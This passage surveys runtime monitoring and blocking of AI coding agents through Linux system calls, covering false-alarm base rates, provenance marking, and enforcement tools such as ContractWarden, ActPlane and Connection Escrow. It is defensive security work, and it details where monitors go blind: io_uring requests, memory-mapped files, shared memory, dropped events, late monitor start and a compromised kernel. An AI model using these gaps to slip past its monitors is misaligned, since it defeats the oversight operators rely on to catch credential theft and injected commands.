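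A false-positive rate of 0.009 per cent is also hard to confirm. A tester would need about 33,000 legitimate sessions with no false alarms to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no higher. The collection by King and colleagues has about 2,300 sessions that count as legitimate. A detector that judges single events needs an even lower rate, because one false alarm per million events would mean 35 a day at that collection's average session length. The separate baselines for agents' memory and settings files flagged between 8 and 36 per cent of legitimate file events.

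A later version of the argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), considers a small network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 per cent of intrusions at that rate, 58 per cent of its alarms are real. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

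Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. If security analysts react the same way, even a false alarm rate of 0.009 per cent would be too high in the example above.

### Ten false alarms a day in a simulated company

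A team can also compare techniques by how many attacks each one finds without exceeding the number of false alarms the team can handle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) does this with a limit of ten false alarms a day. Its data are simulated and cover a whole company, including laptops, staff accounts and storage systems, so the results are not specific to AI agents.

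Canale modelled the company on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The company has 200 employees and logs about 415,000 events a day. One of the 35 log sources records system calls inside containers. Each of ten 36-hour runs contained 52 attacks and 40 to 55 harmless cases that resembled attacks, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage. Canale trained the detectors on the first 12 hours and scored them on the rest.

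| Technique | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature rules | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Rules that also use lookup tables and counts over time | 69% | 4,310 | 0% |
| The same rules with exceptions | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Order of events | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Behavioural baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Rarity-weighted fusion | 62% | 30 | 49% |
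| Rarity-weighted fusion with exceptions | 63% | 11 | 63% |

For the last column, Canale ranked each technique's alerts from most to least suspicious and counted the attacks found before the false alarms exceeded ten a day. Signature rules found the most attacks overall but none within the limit, probably because a rule tends to give all its matches similar scores, so real attacks don't rank above the thousands of false alarms. The detector that uses the order of events, which is based on Forrest and colleagues' 1996 method, raised three times as many false alarms as the signature rules.

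Signature rules did best on attacks inside containers, where they found 90 per cent. In one of these attacks, a service starts a shell attached to a network connection, and in another, a program tries to load a kernel module. A container that runs one fixed service normally does neither, so a single system call can reveal the attack. General shell rules fail on coding agents, but a rule against loading kernel modules should still work because few coding tasks require it.

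Rarity-weighted fusion combines weak signals about the same person, device or service into one risk score, and it gives less weight to rules that fire often. If a match has score s and its rule fires f times a day, its weight is

w = s / (1 + f/10)

Each new signal of weight w changes the current risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), and the risk halves every six hours. The detector raises an alarm when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that at least two different signals contributed or one signal has a weight of at least 0.5.

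Suppose a rule for new shells has a score of 0.8 and fires 500 times a day. Each match weighs only 0.016. A rule for unusual programs reading private keys has the same score but fires five times a day, so each match weighs 0.53. A rule for connections to new hosts has a score of 0.9 and fires ten times a day, so each match weighs 0.45. A single match on either of the last two rules falls below the alarm threshold of 0.7, but one match on each gives a combined risk of 0.74 and raises an alarm. If the two matches occur six hours apart, the risk reaches only 0.60 and there is no alarm.

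A milder discount, which used the logarithm of f, detected the same share of attacks but raised 290 false alarms a day instead of 30. But the stronger discount also gives a low score to an attack made up of common actions. If an agent starts hundreds of shells a day, an injected shell command adds almost nothing to its risk score unless the command also does something rare.

The results are probably optimistic. Finding the point in the ranking where the tenth false alarm occurs requires knowing which alerts are real, and a team would not know that. The simulated company also faces about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would expect. With one attack a day, rarity-weighted fusion with exceptions would still raise about 11 false alarms and would miss the attack on more than a third of days.

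### Exceptions and grouping

Exceptions reduced false alarms the most. Each exception switched off one rule for one person, device or service if the rule had fired on their harmless activity during the first 12 hours. When Canale added exceptions to the rules with lookup tables, false alarms fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, but the share of attacks found also fell, from 69 to 60 per cent.

A real team has to decide which early activity is harmless, and a mistake could hide an attack already under way. An exception can also hide later attacks. If a team exempts an agent's reads of a project's `.env` file because the tests need it, the rule will not fire when an attacker gets the agent to read that file and steal its contents. A narrower exception that names both the test program and the file hides fewer attacks but takes more work to maintain.

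Grouping alerts lets an analyst open one case instead of many. Canale grouped alerts about the same person, device or service that occurred within 24 hours of the first alert. For agents, the natural group is the session. If 100 false alarms come from 20 sessions, the analyst has 20 cases to examine.

Grouping alerts by session helps only if the false alarms are concentrated in a few sessions. The Falco rules that King and colleagues adapted flagged every session, so a company with 10,000 sessions a day would still have 10,000 cases a day. Grouping can also hide a real alert among harmless ones. An analyst who finds that the first five alerts in a session came from a test run may close the case without reading the sixth.

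One attack can also produce several groups. In the simulation, a technique that passes risk between linked people, devices and services opened 4.3 cases per detected attack, compared with 1.2 for the rules with exceptions. Similarly, an agent that starts a second agent could produce two sessions for one theft, unless the monitor groups them by process tree.

### Two linked events

A rule that requires two events can remove many false alarms if legitimate sessions rarely contain both. Suppose 5 per cent of legitimate sessions open a credential file and 4 per cent contact a new host. If the events are independent, separate rules for each would flag about 880 of 10,000 legitimate sessions, while a rule requiring both would flag about 20.

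In practice, the two events often occur in the same session, as when a developer fetches code from a new server over SSH. If half of the sessions that open a credential file also contact a new host, the combined rule flags 250 sessions a day. Requiring the same process to do both would still flag the SSH fetches, because `ssh` itself reads the key and makes the connection.

The combined rule also misses more attacks. If the monitor detects each event 90 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, it detects both only 81 per cent of the time. Some thefts never produce both events. The Nx script, for instance, got its GitHub token by running `gh`, without opening a credential file itself.

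The second event also takes time to arrive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting is reasonable when an agent does something mildly odd, such as listing the files in an unfamiliar folder. It is riskier after the agent has read a private key, because the agent may upload the key within a second.

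### Programs that look alike and the context that separates them

Some false alarms occur because different programs make almost the same system calls. In *ProvAgent*, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) built a detector that learns from provenance records how programs with a given name normally behave, and does the same for files and network ports. It raises an alert when, for example, a web server starts to behave like a file-search tool.

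The team tested the detector on recordings of staged attacks from exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In one data set, it correctly flagged 19 malicious items and missed 53. It also flagged 1,941 of about 268,000 harmless processes, files and connections. That is a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent, but about 99 per cent of the alerts were false, much as Axelsson's formula predicts.

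Most of the false alarms came from programs with similar low-level calls. The detector confused `mv`, which moves a file, with `sleep`, which waits for a set time, because both run briefly and perform only a few file operations. It also confused two parts of a mail system that work with the same files. Agents run many short commands like `mv` and `sleep`, so a similar detector would probably make these mistakes often on agent sessions.

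Orthrus, a stricter detector, raised no false alarms on the same data and correctly flagged 10 malicious items. Yan and colleagues consider it too strict because it misses so many malicious items, and on another data set it found nothing. But the malicious items in an attack are connected, so 10 alerts could be enough to start an investigation.

ProvAgent uses a second stage to filter out false alarms. Language models compare each alert with the same program's normal behaviour and with the most similar harmless behaviour of other programs. When both comparisons were removed, the models treated ordinary irregularities as attacks and kept widening the investigation until it ran out of computing resources. Like other baselines, the comparisons need a recording of activity known to be harmless.

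Context about people and tasks can reduce false alarms too. In Canale's simulation, removing the inventory that links each device to its owner raised rarity-weighted fusion's false alarms from 31 to 51 a day, because a person's account and laptop were then counted separately and both could raise alarms. The share of attacks found barely changed. For an agent, the equivalent would be a record that links each session to its user, project and task.

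Context can also reveal thefts that would otherwise look normal. None of the techniques that worked within an alert limit detected the simulated thefts of whole database tables or the unusually large copies between sites. Canale then added baselines for how much data each account normally reads from each table, and how much moves between sites, at each hour of the day. These baselines detected 29 of the 39 cases and added no false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour detected 24 and added 10 false alarms, all during nightly backups. Canale designed the baselines after seeing which attacks the other techniques had missed, so the result doesn't show how well they would work on new kinds of theft.

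The team has to keep such context up to date. If it moves its backups to the afternoon or gives an agent a new task, normal work will raise alarms until someone updates the records. Volume baselines would also miss the theft of a private key, because the file is usually only a few kilobytes.

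## Data that travels through files, and what system-call monitoring does not see

A monitor that follows only an agent's process tree loses track of data that leaves the tree through a file. Data left this way in the Nx attack, when the agent's parent process read the list of paths that the agent had written.

In September 2026, Dongxu Cui and four colleagues described a monitor for such cases in *Agent-Warden*. The monitor marks the agent's process and passes the mark to every file and process that the agent may have influenced, including processes outside its process tree.

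The trace below is invented, but it follows the paper's test and uses its process numbers and file names.

```
1 [1001] clone(...)                                           = 1002
2 [1002] openat(AT_FDCWD, "intermediate_config.tmp", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT, 0644) = 3
3 [1002] write(3, <data>, 96)                                 = 96
4 [1003] rename("intermediate_config.tmp", "target_cpuinfo")  = 0
5 [1005] clone(...)                                           = 1004
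6 [1004] openat(AT_FDCWD, "target_cpuinfo", O_RDONLY)         = 3
7 [1004] read(3, <data>, 131072)                              = 96
```

Process 1001 is the agent, and 1002 is a script that it starts. The script writes a file and runs `mv` (process 1003) to rename it. Process 1005 is another script, which runs independently of the agent. It starts `cat`, a program that prints files, and `cat` reads the renamed file. A monitor that followed only the agent's process tree would miss lines 5 to 7, and one that searched for the file's old name would also miss the read.

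### Four rules for passing on a mark

| Event | Effect on the marks |
|---|---|
| A marked process starts a child or runs a new program | The child gets the mark, and the process keeps its own |
| A marked process writes to a file | The file gets the mark |
| A process reads a marked file | The process gets the mark |
| A marked child process ends | Its parent gets the mark |

The monitor applies the rules only to operations that succeed. It attaches a file's mark to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, so the mark remains when the file is renamed. The last rule keeps short-lived helper programs connected to the process that started them, because that process often uses what the helper found.

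The paper combines the rules in one formula:

τ(t+1) = τ(t) ∨ (τ(t) ⊗ C(t))

Here τ(t) is a row of ones and zeros with one position for each process and file, where 1 means marked. C(t) is a square matrix for the event at time t, with a single 1 in the row of the object that passes on influence and the column of the object that receives it. The symbol ⊗ stands for matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of multiplying and adding, and ∨ stands for "or" in each position. A rename passes on no influence, so it leaves τ unchanged.

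In the example, let the four positions be the agent, the script, the file and `cat`.

| Event | Position of the 1 in C | τ after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | – | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The agent starts the script | Row 1, column 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| The script writes the file | Row 2, column 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| `mv` renames the file | – | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| `cat` reads the file | Row 3, column 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

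When the script writes the file, τ is (1, 1, 0, 0). The script is marked, so the multiplication gives (0, 0, 1, 0), and combining the two rows with "or" gives (1, 1, 1, 0). For a read, the file comes first because the data flows from the file to the process. If `cat` had read the file before the script wrote to it, the multiplication would have given (0, 0, 0, 0) and `cat` would have stayed unmarked.

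Because C contains a single 1, the monitor can handle each event by copying a mark from one object to another if the first has it. It does this in the kernel, without matrices, and sends a record of the event to a program outside the kernel, which builds a graph of how the mark spread.

The same rules would have linked the Nx theft to the agent, as long as the monitor recognised the agent when it started. The malicious script would have received the mark when the agent ended, before the script opened the private keys on the list.

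### The same chain in 120 runs

The team built two versions of the monitor. One keeps the marks in a table indexed by process number. It has to delete each entry when the process ends, because Linux reuses process numbers and an unrelated process could otherwise inherit a mark. The other attaches the marks to the kernel's records of processes and files, so each mark disappears along with its record.

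The team ran the test 30 times with each version on each of two machines, one x86-64 and one ARM64. The researchers inspected the graphs by hand and found the complete chain in all 120 runs. Langfuse, a platform that records what an agent's own software reports, did not link the later read to the agent. The team notes that Langfuse could make this link if every program involved passed on a shared identifier, but the separate script did not.

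The slowdown test ran 1,000 cycles of starting programs and reading, writing and renaming files. The table gives the average and standard deviation over 90 rounds.

| Machine | Marks in a table | Marks attached to kernel records |
|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | 0.2% ± 1.2 | 1.1% ± 1.4 |
| ARM64 | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.5% ± 0.4 |

The x86-64 averages are smaller than their standard deviations, so they show only that the slowdown there was small.

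The 120 successes show that the software applies its rules reliably, but not how many attacks it would catch, because each run used the same predefined task and the team knew what graph to expect. The paper also gives no false-positive rate. Agent-Warden produces a graph rather than alerts, so to measure one, someone would have to decide which marked events deserve an alert and then test that rule on legitimate sessions.

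The test also covers only a short delay. The last read came long after the agent's main work had ended, but only about 77 seconds into the recording. In the version that attaches marks to kernel records, a file's mark lasts only while the kernel keeps the file's inode in memory, so a restart or a severe memory shortage erases it. A false note that sits in an agent's memory file for weeks could easily outlast its mark. One proposed fix is to store marks on disk with the files, but this would take extra work to maintain and slow the monitor down.

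### Why the marks spread too far

A mark means that the agent may have influenced an object, not that the object contains any of the agent's data. In the example, the exit rule marks process 1005 when `cat` ends, even if process 1005 does not use what `cat` read. Every program that process 1005 starts after that also gets the mark, and so does every file those programs write.

In the crontab attack described by Bao and colleagues, the scheduler reads the marked crontab, so Agent-Warden's rules would mark the scheduler and then the job the agent planted. But they would also mark every other job the scheduler started afterwards. If an operator set an alert for marked processes that contact an unfamiliar host, a nightly backup job could trigger it.

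The exit rule can also mark the wrong parent. When a process outlives its parent, Linux assigns it a new one, which may be `systemd`, the program that starts most of a machine's services. If the reassigned process is marked, `systemd` gets the mark when that process ends and could pass it on to each service it starts. The Agent-Warden team lists this as a case to refine.

Researchers call this problem dependency explosion, and it long predates coding agents. *HADES* (2024), a study of attacks on company networks, explains that provenance systems treat each input to a long-running process as a possible cause of all its later outputs. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that the resulting graphs can have over a million links, many of them from routine system operations. An agent session that runs all afternoon is such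 a long-running process.

One remedy is to let marks expire. *Marlin* (2024), an attack detector, removes them after a set time or number of steps. A strict limit reduces false links but also removes real ones. The mark in the example takes three steps to reach `cat`, so a two-step limit would remove it too early, and a 30-minute limit would miss the crontab job that runs an hour later.

ActPlane uses more specific marks, giving each source its own label, such as one for data from a `.env` file. A rule that keeps this data off the network then applies only to processes that may have received it, rather than to everything the agent has influenced. These labels also accumulate, so Zheng and colleagues suggest clearing inherited labels by starting a fresh subprocess. ActPlane's rules can also remove labels, but none of the 607 policies that the team translated into rules did so. The team explains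 that the policies came from short tasks, so there is little evidence of how well either remedy works in long sessions.

A 2020 survey, *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*, concludes that only finer-grained data can solve the problem fundamentally. A monitor that could trace which bytes of a file ended up in a message would not need to mark everything the process did after reading the file. System calls don't reveal this, because the program combines its inputs in its own memory.

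### Reads, writes and messages without their own system calls

A program needs the kernel to open a file or reach a network, which gives a sound basis for the claim in *AgentSight* that with kernel-level monitoring "no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved". But a monitor records only the events it attaches to. AgentSight attaches to selected calls and discards events outside the agent's process tree, so it would discard the read by `cat`. Zheng and colleagues claim only that ActPlane checks every event that reaches one of the hooks it uses.

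Some file and network activity produces no system calls of its own. With io_uring, a Linux interface for fast input and output, a program places requests in memory that it shares with the kernel. A busy program can make millions of requests with few system calls or none. Chowdhury (2026) explains in *uringscope* that strace records the setup of this shared memory but none of the requests in it.

The kernel has about 18 tracepoints for io_uring requests, and Chowdhury's tool uses them to reconstruct each request. On workloads limited by disk speed, its lower-overhead mode reduced throughput by 0.7 to 9.9 per cent. Kernel developers have repeatedly renamed or changed these tracepoints, so a monitor that relies on them needs regular maintenance. A monitor could instead use an LSM hook for opening files, which also runs when the request comes through io_uring.

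An operator can also restrict io_uring. Docker's default settings already block it, and Chowdhury names databases and storage software as its main users, so many coding agents could do without it. Until recently, container software could only block io_uring entirely or leave it unfiltered, because seccomp cannot examine requests in shared memory. The merge request *io_uring cBPF filter support* (Axboe, 2026) added filters for individual operations, and Leemhuis reports that Linux 7.0 includes them. Child processes inherit their parent's filter and cannot loosen it, according to the Linux manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*. The filter doesn't affect shared memory set up earlier, so an operator should install it before the agent starts.

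Memory-mapped files cause a similar gap, because a program can read or change them after `mmap` without further system calls. A monitor can narrow the gap by treating the mapping as a read, and also as a write if the program may change the file. It would then also mark files that the program could have changed but didn't.

Processes can also exchange data without a file, through a pipe or a shared region of memory. Once the region is set up, sharing data through it requires no further system calls. Agent-Warden covers neither pipes nor shared memory. An agent's pipes usually connect it to programs it started, which are already marked, so the gap matters more for exchanges between unrelated programs. A monitor could mark pipes as it marks files, and treat all processes that share a memory region as having exchanged data, but both measures would spread the marks further.

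LSM hooks don't necessarily cover these exchanges. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of Linux 4.3 that found hooks missing for pipes, repeated messages over a connection and some shared-memory operations. The kernel has since gained some of them.

### Encrypted content and actions on other machines

System calls don't reveal the content of encrypted messages. AgentSight partly addresses this by copying the unencrypted text at the encryption library. A company can also route its agents' traffic through a gateway that decrypts and logs it. Either method gives the monitoring team access to source code and private conversations, so the team has to protect those records.

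Most monitors do not inspect the content of files, even when it is unencrypted. ActPlane is one of these, yet 38 per cent of the policies that its team collected depend on file content. Many of these policies concern coding style rather than theft, but detecting the false notes in agents' memory files also requires inspecting content.

A tool may also do its work on another machine. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes MCP servers that run either as processes on the developer's machine or as remote services. A system-call monitor can record the files a local server opens and the programs it starts. If a remote server deletes a customer database, a monitor on the developer's machine records only an encrypted exchange, which may look the same as a harmless query.

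Logs at the other end would narrow this gap, but they may not exist. *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that the MCP specification doesn't require a log of tool calls. The specification also lets a server change a tool's definition after the user has approved it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), which describes itself as the first structured measurement of remote MCP servers, examines whether companies that route agents to these servers have enough information to decide which servers to trust. A company's own gateway could record each tool call and its result, but not what the server did in between. An investigator needs the service's own audit log to see that.

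Some agents run entirely in the cloud. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that GitHub's cloud coding agent leaves no trace on the developer's laptop because it edits files and runs tests on a remote machine. A monitor would have to run on the cloud machine, and usually only the provider can install one there.

### Lost events, late starts and a compromised kernel

A monitor in the kernel passes events through a buffer of limited size to a program outside the kernel. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a study of tracing on Android phones, explains that a common type of buffer silently overwrites the oldest events when new ones arrive faster than the program can read them.

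Houssel and colleagues measured the losses on Linux by running five provenance systems under three heavy workloads: 50,000 network connections, 50,000 new files and 50,000 program starts. The four systems that build graphs lost 90 to 100 per cent of their events in most tests. The fifth, eAudit, lost none, but it outputs only a stream of events, so the graph has to be built later. Few agent sessions would sustain such loads, though a large software build might briefly come close.

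The effect of a lost event depends on the monitor's design. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) warns that a missing event can cut the link between two parts of an attack. In Agent-Warden, the kernel updates the mark before it sends the record. If the record is lost, `cat` still has its mark, but the graph no longer shows how `cat` got it. The Agent-Warden paper does not report how many records were lost in its tests.

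Operators can find out that events are missing because Falco counts the ones it drops. A sample report in its documentation shows a machine with 96 processors handling about 93,500 events a second without losing any. An older Falco manual describes settings that respond to a loss by logging it, raising an alert or stopping the monitor. Larger buffers and filtering inside the kernel both reduce losses. But the Falco documentation warns that kernel filtering can slow the monitored programs and can't easily relate one event to another.

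A recorded event can also be wrong. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 have at least one argument that refers to the program's own memory. The contents of that memory may change after a monitor reads them and before the kernel uses them. LSM hooks are more reliable here because they run after the kernel has made its own copy.

If the monitor starts after the agent, its record lacks the agent's earlier actions. It may be unable to identify the file or connection a descriptor refers to, and files the agent has already written are unmarked. The simplest remedy is to start monitoring when the machine starts. ActPlane similarly requires a privileged process to load its main rules before the agent runs. A monitor that has to start late can recover some of the missing information from the kernel's list of open files. Chowdhury's tool does this for io_uring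 and counts the completed requests whose start it missed, so the user can see how incomplete the record is.

All these monitors depend on the kernel. Agent-Warden and ActPlane both assume that the attacker doesn't control it, since an attacker who did could alter the records or stop them. By default, only privileged users can load kernel modules or eBPF programs, so running the agent without administrator rights removes the most direct route to controlling the kernel. Sending records to another machine as they arrive protects the evidence collected before a compromise, but later records may still be false. A monitor outside the agent's virtual machine would not depend on the agent's kernel, but it would have less detail about individual processes.

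### macOS and Windows

The general approach also applies to macOS and Windows, but the tools mostly don't. Agent-Warden's four rules need only a record of processes starting and ending and of files being read and written, which other operating systems can also provide. But its code depends on Linux kernel structures, and the team tested it only on Linux. *AgentSight* mentions that eBPF is not limited to Linux, but its experiments ran on Ubuntu.

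On macOS, Apple's Endpoint Security framework sends events to approved security software. Some events only notify the software, while others require it to allow or refuse an action. According to *EndpointSecurity and events dropping*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the system stops software that doesn't respond in time, and it can drop events when the kernel produces more than the software can handle. Events have sequence numbers, so the software can detect when some are missing.

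On Windows, Microsoft's logging tool Sysmon records events such as a program loading a library. An example event in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) includes the process number, the program's path and an identifier for that run of the program. The identifier lets a monitor tell two processes apart even if Windows gives them the same number.

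*Detecting Shadow AI* tests a Windows detector that checks only whether an unapproved agent is present. It scans the machine once an hour for agents' settings, installed programs and connections to model providers. In tests with 12 simulated agents and 9 harmless workloads, it found every agent in most of its runs and did not flag any of the ordinary programs built to behave like agents. But it missed agents that ran only briefly and agents inside WSL 2, which runs Linux within Windows. A single scan caught an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. A Linux system-call monitor installed inside WSL 2 could cover the agents there but not the Windows programs around them.

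## Blocking an action before it completes

A process that has connected to an outside machine can send a private key with a single `write` call, before anyone could read an alert. To prevent the loss, a monitor has to block that call or an earlier one.

The table shows a hypothetical theft in which a round trip to the attacker's server takes 20 milliseconds. The `socket` call creates the descriptor the process uses for its connection.

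| Time | Call | Recorder outside the kernel | LSM hook | Held connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 ms | `openat` on the key | Can report it | Can refuse to open the file | No effect |
| 0.05 ms | `read` | Can report it | Can refuse the read | No effect |
| 0.10 ms | `socket` | Can report it | Can refuse to create the socket | No effect |
| 0.15 ms | `connect` begins | Can report it | Can refuse the connection | Keeps the connection from reaching the server |
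| 20.20 ms | `write` sends the key | Can report the loss | Can refuse the send | Keeps the data on the machine until a decision |

A program outside the kernel may still have time to react. When Zheng and colleagues launched a program that broke an ActPlane rule, launching it and delivering the report took a median of 0.18 milliseconds in total. In the example, a simple automatic check could kill the process while `connect` was waiting for the server's reply. A language model judging the action would be far too slow, since a single model turn takes 2 to 10 seconds, according to the same paper. Even a simple check would have much less time if the process already had an open connection, because the process could send the key as soon as it had read it.

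Four recent designs avoid this race. Vigil, ContractWarden and ActPlane can block a call inside the kernel, and Connection Escrow holds each new connection until a separate program approves it.

### Refusing listed files, addresses and programs

Vigil is an open-source tool from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute. It uses three LSM hooks, according to the institute's *Runtime security for AI agents*. The hooks check lists held in the kernel for the file a process opens, the IPv4 address it contacts or the program it starts. If there is a match, the call fails with `EPERM` ("operation not permitted"). A sample profile blocks `/etc/shadow`, the administrator's SSH folder and Amazon cloud credential files.

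Each decision depends on a single call, so Vigil can stop even the first attempt to open a listed file. But its lists can't express rules that depend on earlier calls. An operator can forbid an agent to read a key, but can't allow the read and then block the agent from sending the key to an unknown recipient.

A Vigil profile can also list allowed networks and commands. A program outside the kernel compares the agent's actions with the profile, and a diagram in the Vector Institute's *vigil* shows this program updating the kernel's lists. An entry added after an unexpected connection would block later attempts but not that first connection.

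The project page gives no test results or latency figures, so Vigil's error rates are unknown. Vigil also identifies the agent by its process name, a method Sysdig's researchers found unreliable for some agents.

### Cutting off the network after a sensitive read

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, describe a system that remembers which processes have read a protected file. Before a task starts, a person chooses one of three settings for each listed file:

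- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` refuses access to the file.
- `no_egress` lets a process read the file but then blocks its network traffic.

A language model can suggest the settings, but a person has to confirm them. The software then pauses the agent's process at startup until the kernel has the rules, so the agent can't act before they apply.

ContractWarden gives each process and file a state (L, E). L records which tasks may have influenced it, and E is 1 if it may not use the network. When data may flow from x to y, the new state of y is

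(L_x ∨ L_y, E_x ∨ E_y)

where ∨ means "or". A 1 never turns back into a 0, so the restriction stays for as long as the process or the kernel's record of the file exists. It spreads through child processes, files, pipes and local connections between programs. Unlike the marks in Agent-Warden, an earlier system with the same lead author, it doesn't pass from a child process to its parent when the child ends.

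ContractWarden checks the restriction when a process creates a socket, connects or sends. Checking at send also covers connections that were already open. In one test, a process sent data, read a protected file, and then failed to send anything more over the same connection.

The team tested 19 such properties 30 times each, and all 570 runs gave the intended result. This is good evidence that the kernel enforces the rules as designed. But the team wrote the tests to match its own design and included no realistic agent sessions, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

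In a test that opened, read and closed a file a million times, ContractWarden added less than 0.3 microseconds each time, which increased the running time by 33 to 36 per cent. The median legitimate session recorded by King and colleagues made 633 `openat` calls, so ContractWarden would add about 0.2 milliseconds to it.

ContractWarden can't make exceptions for trusted destinations, and it protects only the files that someone has listed. It can also restrict too much, because it treats opening a file for writing as influencing it, even if the process writes nothing. Removing a rule doesn't free a process that the rule has already restricted. Cui and colleagues leave the safe lifting of restrictions to future work.

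### Rules that depend on earlier events

ActPlane can combine a memory of earlier reads with a list of permitted destinations. The rule below is an untested example in its syntax:

```
source KEY = file "/home/dev/deploy.key"
rule key-stays-in-company:
  block connect endpoint "*" if KEY
  unless target "10.20.0.5"
  because "Use this key only with the company's server."
```

The first line gives the label KEY to any process that reads the file. The rule then blocks labelled processes from connecting to anything except the company's server. A rule can also depend on the order of events. For example, it can stop an agent from saving a code change unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

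Each rule does one of three things: `block` refuses the call before it takes effect, `kill` ends the process just after the call, and `notify` only warns the agent. A `kill` rule on sending data wouldn't prevent a theft, because it would act after the key had been sent. An agent can add rules for itself or a sub-agent while it works, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it started.

Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded pieces of coding work, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 did not. Another agent had translated the rules from ordinary English. ActPlane detected 77 per cent of the violations and wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 legitimate cases (24 per cent). The translation caused 17 of these errors by making rules too broad. Many of the legitimate cases deliberately resembled violations, so the rate of wrong interventions in everyday work may be lower.

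The team also ran 361 tasks from a benchmark of unsafe requests, with rules written from each task's description. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane stopped 78 of these. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks in which the agent had already behaved safely. Some of the misses involved harmful text, and others changes inside a separate service, which ActPlane's hooks did not cover.

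With 32 rules, ActPlane slowed a replay of agent actions by 1.9 per cent and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5 per cent. On tests that only opened and read files, Cui and colleagues found that ActPlane caused slowdowns of 33 to 179 per cent, and ContractWarden 12 to 62 per cent. The two sets of ActPlane results are compatible because an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model rather than opening and reading files.

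Cui and colleagues also ran their 19 security tests once each on ActPlane, which fully passed nine. Some of the other ten tests covered features that ActPlane's developers don't claim it has. The most relevant gap is that ActPlane didn't check data sent over a connection already open.

### Holding a connection for a separate decision

An LSM hook on `connect` must allow or refuse the call without waiting for an answer from a program on another machine. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, gets around this by diverting the connection:

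1. When a process calls `connect`, an eBPF program records the real destination and replaces it with the address of an interceptor, a program on the same machine.
2. The connection appears to succeed. The process sends its first data to the interceptor, which holds it.
3. The interceptor identifies the process and its container, then sends these details and the destination to a verifier. The verifier runs in a separate container, and the agent can't contact it.
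4. The verifier returns a signed decision that applies only to this connection and its first data.
5. If the decision is to allow the connection, the interceptor contacts the real destination and forwards the data. If it is a refusal, or none arrives before a deadline, the interceptor resets the connection.

In the timeline, the process would believe it had sent the key, but the key would still be on the machine.

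Connection Escrow passed all 36 of Gopalakrishna's checks, which included forged, reused and late approvals. It also held connections from child processes and renamed programs. In another test, the agent's settings directed web requests through a proxy, a relay that can refuse them. The proxy stopped a normal web request but missed a connection that ignored the setting, while Connection Escrow blocked both.

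Holding a connection delayed it by a median of 4.3 milliseconds on one machine. The delay rose to 32 milliseconds when 16 agents shared two processors. Most tool calls take much longer, so the delay would rarely matter unless the verifier had to wait for a person. In a test with a one-second deadline and no answer, the interceptor reset the connection after 1,001 milliseconds. A longer deadline would give a person time to decide but keep the agent waiting.

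The prototype holds only TCP connections over IPv4, the older form of internet address. It doesn't hold the name lookup that usually comes before a connection, so the lookup may reach an outside server even if the connection never happens. After approval, the basic system doesn't examine anything beyond the first data.

An optional check covers later data. It copies text at the encryption library, as AgentSight does, and scores every write before releasing it. An earlier version checked only the first write on each connection, so it missed a harmful second request. The newer version blocked that request in tests with three kinds of program. Gopalakrishna recommends this check for honest agents that read hostile text, because hostile code could avoid the library. The scoring model is a placeholder, so the tests don't show how accurately a real one would judge the text.

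### A deployment key under all four designs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to deploy a website. The agent runs a deployment script that reads a key and connects to the company's server. Later, a tampered package inside the same script connects to an unknown host to send out the key. The invented trace omits return values because they depend on the design:

```
1 [801] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/dev/deploy.key", O_RDONLY)
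2 [801] read(3, <key>, 4096)
3 [801] connect(4, 10.20.0.5:22)
4 [801] connect(5, 203.0.113.9:443)
```

| Design and setting | Reading the key | Company's server | Unknown host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigil, key on the blocked list | Refused | Login fails without the key | Allowed, but the script has no key to send |
| Vigil, key not on the list | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless the address is on the list |
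| ContractWarden, key set to `no_egress` | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| ActPlane, with the example rule | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Connection Escrow, only the company's server permitted | Not checked | Held, then allowed | Held, then refused |

Vigil and ContractWarden can protect the key only by blocking the deployment. ContractWarden could also stop the agent itself. The script's output normally returns to the agent through a pipe, and ContractWarden's rules would pass the restriction to the agent along with the output. The agent could then no longer send anything to a model provider over the network.

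ActPlane and Connection Escrow allow the deployment because someone has listed the company's server in advance. If the company moved its website to a new server, both would block the legitimate connection until someone updated the rule. They would also allow a theft through a permitted host, such as GitHub in the Nx attack.

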